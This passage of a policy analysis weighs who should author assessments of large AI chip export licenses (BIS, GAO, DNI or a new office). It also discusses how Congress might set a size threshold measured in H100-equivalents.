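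An independent author would most directly address the problem of officials defending their own decision. GAO already has a legal right to see license information and has audited both kinds of report, but it could not publish confidential material without a change in the law. The Director of National Intelligence knows more about foreign buyers but serves the President. A new office could end up like ACDA, whose influence depended on whether the President was willing to listen. An outside author would also know less about the negotiations than the negotiators. As a practical compromise, BIS could write the assessment and GAO could publish an unclassified review before the sale goes ahead. GAO's reviews of the computer reports were most useful when they came out before the new levels took effect.

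Limiting the duty to the largest deals makes most of the objections easier to answer, but the threshold would be hard to set. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would leave out an order of 35,000 GB300s, or about 87,500 H100-equivalents. The Gulf sales that BIS licensed in November 2025 were that size, and they set the precedent for bigger ones. Congress would therefore have to count everything that one owner buys over a period such as two years, and update the threshold as chips improve. The duty would also have to cover rules, not just licenses, because an administration could otherwise avoid it by exempting a buyer from licensing, as BIS did for G42 in July.
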